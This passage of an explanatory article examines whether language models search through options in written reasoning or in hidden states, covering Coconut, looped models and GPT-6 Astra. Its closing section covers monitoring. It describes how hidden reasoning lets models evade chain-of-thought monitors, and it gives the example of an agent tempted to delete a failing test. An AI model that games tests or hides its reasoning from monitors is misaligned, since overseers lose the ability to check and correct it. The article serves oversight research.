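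The theory assumes that the model never resumes from a step it has already rejected, but real models do. Wolf and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes loop, and that looping caused many of the failed chains. They also measured how a small R1-style model's chance of success on AIME 2025 changed after each self-correction. Even in chains that ended correctly, most corrections made little difference, some lowered the chance, and a few raised it greatly.

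One cause may be that chains often don't name the earlier state the model is returning to. The Game of 24 example does, with "back to 4, 4 and 10", but a typical chain has something like "let me try another way", and the model has to work out which earlier state that means. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) tested this in *LinTree* on block stacking, finding a path through a grid, and Sokoban, a box-pushing game. They compared models that could see their whole search history with an outside search program whose language-model judge saw only the current state. The history alone did not reliably give the models an advantage. When each new step also named the earlier state it continued from, the models solved more problems and searched more efficiently than both the ordinary reasoning models and the outside program.

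### Running branches in parallel

A single chain can explore only one branch at a time. *TSLM* (2026) trains a model to write several next steps from the same partial solution and link them into a tree:

$$\pi_\theta(s)=\{T(s,a_1),\dots,T(s,a_k)\}$$

Here $s$ is the partial solution, $a_1$ to $a_k$ are different next steps, and $T(s,a)$ is the partial solution after step $a$. In the Game of 24, the model could write 4 + 9, 13 − 9 and 10 − 4 as three branches from the same four numbers. Each branch includes the partial solution it starts from, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a phrase like "another way".

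*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) describes a method that keeps the branches separate for longer. The model writes several complete drafts in parallel, condenses them into short notes, and uses the notes to write a better answer. It does this for one or more rounds. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to work this way. On mathematics problems, the method was more accurate than writing one long chain with the same number of tokens in sequence.

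That comparison holds waiting time roughly equal, but not total computation. Eight 2,000-token drafts written in parallel take about as long as one, but they contain 16,000 tokens. The model also can't use the mistakes in one draft to improve another until it reads them together, so the early correction that Wolf and colleagues describe can help only between rounds.

### Search, or text that looks like one?

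A written chain works as a search only if its options really differ and its judgements affect which option the model chooses. Backtracking should also help more than spending the same tokens on new attempts. A chain can have the form of a search, with several options and the word "wait", without meeting these conditions.

In Countdown, a program can easily check whether options are distinct by comparing their partial results. Xiang and colleagues found that in general mathematics, even advanced models repeat many steps in different words. Reinforcement learning may make this worse, since Matsutani and colleagues found that it reduced the variety of both correct and incorrect chains.

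The best evidence about judgement comes from *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which 27 models played four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. For the 14 models with complete chains, the researchers used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 chains into trees of the moves considered. These models looked ahead an average of 1.8 moves. Those that considered more first moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves considered.

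They then tried to predict each move from the tree, either by scoring only the positions after the first move or by using everything the model had written about later moves. Ignoring the later moves gave better predictions for every model they could fit. Where the two methods disagreed and one was right, the one that ignored later moves was right 1,236 times and the other 512 times. Removing paragraphs from the chains also showed that the choice of move depended mainly on the shallow parts. By contrast, earlier research had found that a deeper search better predicted human players' moves.

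So these models used part of their written search and made little use of the rest. The extra text still had some use, since GPT-OSS-120B considered more moves and won more often with a larger reasoning budget. The study covers one unfamiliar game and excludes leading commercial models, whose makers publish only summaries of the models' chains. A model trained by reinforcement learning on this game might learn to use its deeper analysis.

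Whether going back is a good use of tokens depends on the task. Xiang and colleagues recount that Snell and colleagues found a model trained to revise its answers did better on mathematics with a series of revisions than with the same number of independent attempts. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared models that wrote out their backtracking with models that wrote solutions directly and tried several times, using equal computation. The backtracking models did better on one puzzle, Sudoku, and worse on another, Countdown.

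This changes how to interpret the Stream of Search result, which also came from Countdown. The model trained on clean solutions solved half as many puzzles, but it had one short attempt at each, while the model trained on search could write thousands of tokens. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* suggests two reasons why the backtracking models did worse than the direct ones on Countdown. They had learned to imitate an inefficient search program, and training them to write out every step may have made them less likely to work some steps out internally. Reinforcement learning then improved the backtracking models greatly and the direct ones much less, probably because a model that can already backtrack can learn when backtracking helps.

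## Can a model search in its hidden states?

Small networks can learn to search a graph in their hidden states, and 2026 experiments that altered those states support this. The evidence for large language models is weaker. They can now do much more reasoning without writing it down than they could a few years ago, but experiments so far don't show that they compare whole lines of reasoning internally. Some patterns that looked like hidden search also appeared in models that lacked the mechanism researchers thought produced them.

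### Choosing without writing

Alex Mallen tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a very simple search, in which the model had to score every item on a list and pick the highest. Each item was a row of digits and a position, and its score was the digit at that position. For example, if the items are the second digit of 312, the first of 231 and the third of 123, the scores are 1, 2 and 3, so the correct pick is the third item.

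Both models did much better when they could write out their reasoning first. When they had to answer at once, GPT-4 had some success if the instructions came before the list, but neither model could do the task if the instructions came after it.

One explanation is that each layer of an ordinary transformer runs only once at each token position. To score ten items in parallel at one position, the network would need ten copies of the circuit that scores an item. If the instructions come before the list, the model can run the same circuit at each item's position and leave only the comparison for the end. The results fit this explanation. But GPT-4 also did poorly at finding a single item's value when the instructions came last, so comparing the items may not have been the main difficulty.

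Newer models can use extra positions even when the text there is meaningless. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that adding a row of numbers before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had found no such benefit from dots.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured the task length, in human working time, at which models succeed 50% of the time without written reasoning. This length doubled roughly once a year, about half as fast as for software tasks with written reasoning. GPT-5.5 reached about 3 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes, well above the trend.

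That estimate is rough, because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks. The raw data gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the figure to 19 minutes. The scores on individual tasks don't depend on this assumption:

| Task, answered without a chain | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
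|---|---|---|
| Following a series of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Astra improved less on Sudoku and KenKen, where a solver often has to try a value and reject it, than on look-ups, where each step leads directly to the next.

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* tested how many such steps the model can take. One question asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor gave his name to the airport of a certain capital city, which the question identifies more or less directly:

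| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital furthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Albert Einstein's birth city" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds a fact to look up, and Astra's accuracy falls each time. By comparison, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* found that GPT-4 correctly answered only 9.7% of questions that combined two facts, and that every model it tested was at or near chance on questions that combined four.

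These questions have a single path from the clue to the answer, so a model can solve them without considering an alternative. Correct answers are evidence of longer hidden reasoning, but not of hidden search. Accuracy on chess puzzles can't show that a network searches either, because it might recognise a good move without comparing it with others. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell whether it does.

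### Looking ahead in chess and verse

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They ran the network without its usual search program, on positions chosen to have one clearly best line of play. A simple classifier could use the network's internal activity to predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

The network also used this information. Altering its activity at the square where the later move would end made it much worse at choosing its immediate move. Altering the activity at most other squares had much less effect.

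In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line. Claude normally ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green" instead.

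In both cases, the model represented something several steps ahead and used it to choose what came next. But a search also has to compare alternatives. The chess network may have represented only one sequence of moves. Claude had two candidate rhymes, but the experiment didn't show that it worked out a line for each and compared them. It could have picked a rhyme first and then written towards it.

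### Feeding a hidden state back

Researchers have also tried to build models that can search internally. The best-known method is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*.

An ordinary model finishes each pass with a hidden state, a long list of numbers at the last token position, from which it produces the next token. Coconut skips the token and feeds the state itself back in:

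$$e_{t+1}=h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$, and $e_{t+1}$ is the input at the next position. After a fixed number of these hidden steps, the model returns to writing words. A written token commits the model to one option, but a hidden state can contain information about several.

Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on complete written chains of reasoning. At each later stage, they replaced one more written step, working from the start of the chain, with one or two hidden steps and trained the model to predict the remaining text. A hidden step had to help with that prediction but didn't have to encode the written step it replaced.

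ProsQA is a set of logic puzzles with made-up words. For example, a model might be told that every dax is a wug and every wug is a blicket, then have to decide whether Rex, a dax, is a blicket or a gorple. The statements in a puzzle form a graph with many dead ends. Coconut solved 97.0% of the puzzles, compared with 77.5% for a model that wrote out its steps.

To see what the hidden steps contained, the researchers made the model return to words early and recorded the probability of each possible next concept. In one puzzle, "lempus" was the most probable concept after one hidden step, at 0.33. After two steps, "rorpus" was the most probable, at 0.87, although the first concept on the path to it was "grimpus", not "lempus". The researchers interpreted this as breadth-first search, which explores all the options at one depth before going deeper.

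Coconut scored 34.1% on GSM8K, below the 42.9% of written chains but above the 16.5% of a model that answered directly. One possible reason, described in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), is that hidden states can keep several paths open but accumulate noise from step to step, while written tokens commit the model to one path and allow precise calculation.

### Many branches in one vector

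Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Reasoning by Superposition* how one vector could hold a whole set of branches. Suppose that arrows lead from R to A and B, from A to C, from B to D and from D to E. The question is whether E or F can be reached from R. A written chain that goes from R to A to C reaches a dead end and has to turn back. In their construction, the hidden state after $c$ steps is instead

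$$h^{(c)}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v\in V_c}u_v$$

where $V_c$ is the set of points within $c$ steps of R, $|V_c|$ is the number of points in it, and $u_v$ is the vector for point $v$. The vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other, so adding them doesn't mix them up.

| Hidden step | Points in the vector | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | R | 1.00 |
| 1 | R, A, B | 0.58 |
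| 2 | R, A, B, C, D | 0.45 |
| 3 | R, A, B, C, D, E | 0.41 |

At each step, the network's attention finds every arrow that starts at a point in the vector and adds the point where that arrow ends. A later part of the network removes noise and makes the weights equal again. After three steps, the vector contains E with a weight of 0.41 and doesn't contain F, so the answer is E.

Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve any such problem this way, as long as the number of hidden steps exceeds the graph's diameter, the longest distance between two connected points. The best known method for a written chain takes a number of steps proportional to $n^2$ for a graph with $n$ points. But nobody has proved that written chains need that many, so the advantage of hidden steps may be smaller than it looks. The construction also needs vectors whose length is about the size of the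 model's vocabulary, and real language models use shorter ones.

They then trained a two-layer model from scratch. It solved nearly all of a set of ProsQA puzzles, while models that wrote out their reasoning solved about 75% with two layers and 83% with 12. The training data showed only the correct path, but the hidden states also resembled other points at the same depth.

### The same pattern without the mechanism

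Hao and colleagues also trained a model in the same stages but replaced the hidden steps with a fixed "pause" token, so no hidden state was fed back into the model. It solved 96.6% of the ProsQA puzzles, almost the same as Coconut. The training stages could therefore explain most of the gain on these puzzles.

Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. The pause model showed the same apparent breadth-first search as Coconut, with the correct option becoming more likely at greater depth. The researchers also removed the hidden steps after training to see whether the models needed them. CODI, in the last row, learns to compress written chains into hidden states.

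| Model | Graph puzzles | Without hidden steps | Arithmetic | Without hidden steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut needed its hidden steps for arithmetic but not for the graph puzzles, which were the main evidence for search. The version with mixed stages did better at arithmetic without hidden steps. It may have gone back to writing out its steps, since *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) found that mixing the stages teaches Coconut to write out whatever it hasn't done in hidden steps.

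*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) suggests that Coconut instead finds the answer to the puzzles while reading the question, then copies it through the hidden steps. In pretrained models that had learned Coconut's method, the final answer was already the most likely concept at the first hidden step and stayed so throughout. Removing the hidden steps lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point in four models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

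In models trained from scratch, by contrast, the hidden states gave most weight to the correct next step and some to the alternatives. Without these states, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. Wide networks also did better than deep ones of the same size. With about 15 million parameters, a model with two wide layers reached 96.0% accuracy, while one with twelve narrow layers reached 72.4%. This fits Zhu and colleagues' theory, in which the hidden state must be wide enough to represent every branch of the search.

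The researchers think ordinary pretraining works against this kind of search because it teaches a model to settle on one next token. They also tested Soft Thinking, which feeds a model a blend of likely next tokens, weighted by probability. Inside the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, the blend had almost the same effect as the most likely token alone. When the model was uncertain, it was often choosing among punctuation marks or among prepositions, which has little to do with comparing strategies.

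### A search that responds to intervention

Cheng and Zhang (2026) report stronger evidence in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*. They trained five versions of a four-layer transformer from scratch on graph puzzles whose solutions took three to six steps, then tested them on puzzles that took seven to twelve. The two versions that used hidden steps and learned only from questions and answers did best on the longer puzzles, while the version that had learned to write out proofs did worst.

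The models without hidden steps relied partly on shortcuts. In the training puzzles, for example, fewer arrows tended to point to the correct option than to the wrong one. When the researchers changed the number of arrows without changing the correct answer, accuracy fell sharply for the model that answered directly and the one with pause tokens, but changed far less for the hidden-step models.

The clearest results came from a version of the model that had access only to its six hidden states, not the question, when it answered. Cheng and Zhang made pairs of puzzles that differed in two arrows at a chosen depth, so that the correct answer switched from one option to the other. They ran the model on both puzzles, moved one hidden state from the second run into the first, and let the model continue.

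If the model searches outwards from the starting point, an early hidden state should reflect a change near the start but not one far away. Consistent with this, transplanting early states could switch the answer only when the change was near the start, while deeper changes took effect only through later states. For a change at depth 4 in eight-step puzzles, the best-timed transplant raised the share of switched answers by about 70 percentage points.

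They also found that eight of the network's 20 components were enough to reproduce its choice on 91% of the longer puzzles, compared with 56% for eight components chosen at random. One attention head finds the statements that start from points the model has already reached and retrieves the points they lead to. Another component helps add these points to the next hidden state. This is very close to the procedure in Zhu and colleagues' proof, except that a single hidden step can cover more than one step in the graph.

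This is good evidence of a simple kind of hidden search. The model finds every point it can reach, then checks which option is among them. It doesn't need to estimate which branches are promising or abandon the bad ones. That works for a graph with a few dozen points, but a problem with ten options at each of six steps has a million possible paths, and a model couldn't keep them all in one vector. Cheng and Zhang also caution that their results may not extend to large pretrained models or ordinary problems.

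### Running the same layers again

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped models, take a different approach. They run the same group of layers several times before producing each token:

$$h_i=R(h_{i-1}),\qquad i=1,\dots,K$$

where $R$ is the repeated group of layers, $h_i$ is the hidden state after $i$ loops and $K$ is the number of loops. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model from 2025, has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it. With 30 loops, a token goes through the equivalent of 124 layers. Looping also weakens the argument that a model needs a separate copy of its scoring circuit for each candidate, because one circuit could score a different candidate in each loop.

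Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops, so researchers can stop it after any loop and read its current answer. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) does this with 260 multiple-choice questions. When asked what starfish are, the model first spread probability across the four options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm".

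They counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three loops in a row and the model later settled on another. This happened in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. The model also took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

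The accuracy figure doesn't show that backtracking helped, because the questions where the model switched may have differed from the others. Only 52% of switches ended at the correct answer, so the 34% is probably a relative difference, between about 39% and 52%. A better test would be to stop the model from switching and check whether accuracy falls.

A model can also change its answer without searching. It might first respond to a superficial similarity and then give more weight to its stored information about starfish, without exploring what follows from each option. Cui and Ye didn't alter the hidden states, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

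### Can feedback reinforce hidden search?

Feedback training works by comparing different attempts, which is difficult when the reasoning is hidden. In Coconut, the question fully determines the hidden steps. If a model samples eight answers to one question, all eight have the same hidden steps, so GRPO has no differences between hidden steps to compare. The reward can still change these steps indirectly, because adjusting the probability of the answer also adjusts the computation that led to it. Developers can add random noise to the hidden states to make them vary between attempts.

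According to Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, Butt and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models with continuous chains and got mathematics results comparable to those of written chains. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues didn't examine those models, so it is unknown whether those models search. Looped models are easier to train with feedback because they still sample ordinary tokens, so the usual methods apply. But a process reward for written steps can't score the steps inside a loop, because they produce no text.

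Rewarding correct answers should strengthen a hidden search if the model sometimes carries one out and succeeds more often when it does. None of these experiments tested that. Cheng and Zhang's models developed a search from correct answers alone, but they learned by imitating those answers, using 400,000 examples of one kind of puzzle. When Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on GSM8K without the written stages, it scored 14.4%, slightly worse than a model with no hidden steps.

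### What overseers lose

When a model writes out its alternatives, an overseer can read which options it considered and why it rejected them. An agent might write that it could delete a failing test but should fix the code instead. If it makes the same comparison in its hidden states, the overseer sees only the corrected code and can't tell how close the agent came to deleting the test. Written reasoning can also leave out important causes of a decision, but an overseer can at least check what is written.

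Reading the hidden states is only a partial substitute. Cui and Ye argue that looped models are unusually transparent because researchers can decode an answer after every loop. But this shows only which answer the model would give at that point, not why. Aswal and colleagues' results also suggest that a pattern that looks like search may have no effect on the answer.

This became a practical concern with GPT-6 Astra. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes how news that Astra uses recurrent depth alarmed safety researchers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use of recurrent depth. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, he said Astra's hidden sequential computation was not much greater than GPT-4's. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine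 learning, points out that looping doesn't itself suppress the written chain of thought, and that a larger ordinary model may also need to write less.

There are two objections to this reassurance. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* suggests that looping may help more than the number of layers implies, because the model gets several chances to retrieve facts and can pass on far more information than a single token could. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* notes that in some looped designs, the early loops at one token can read results from the late loops at previous tokens. Hidden reasoning in those models could then continue from token to token without going through the text, so a limit on loops per token wouldn't limit the total.

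OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and these tests don't show whether looping was responsible. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, also from Redwood Research, describes a way to measure this, based on how much sequential computation a model can do without writing anything down. A low figure would mean that any hidden search had to be short, but a high one wouldn't show that the model searches at all.
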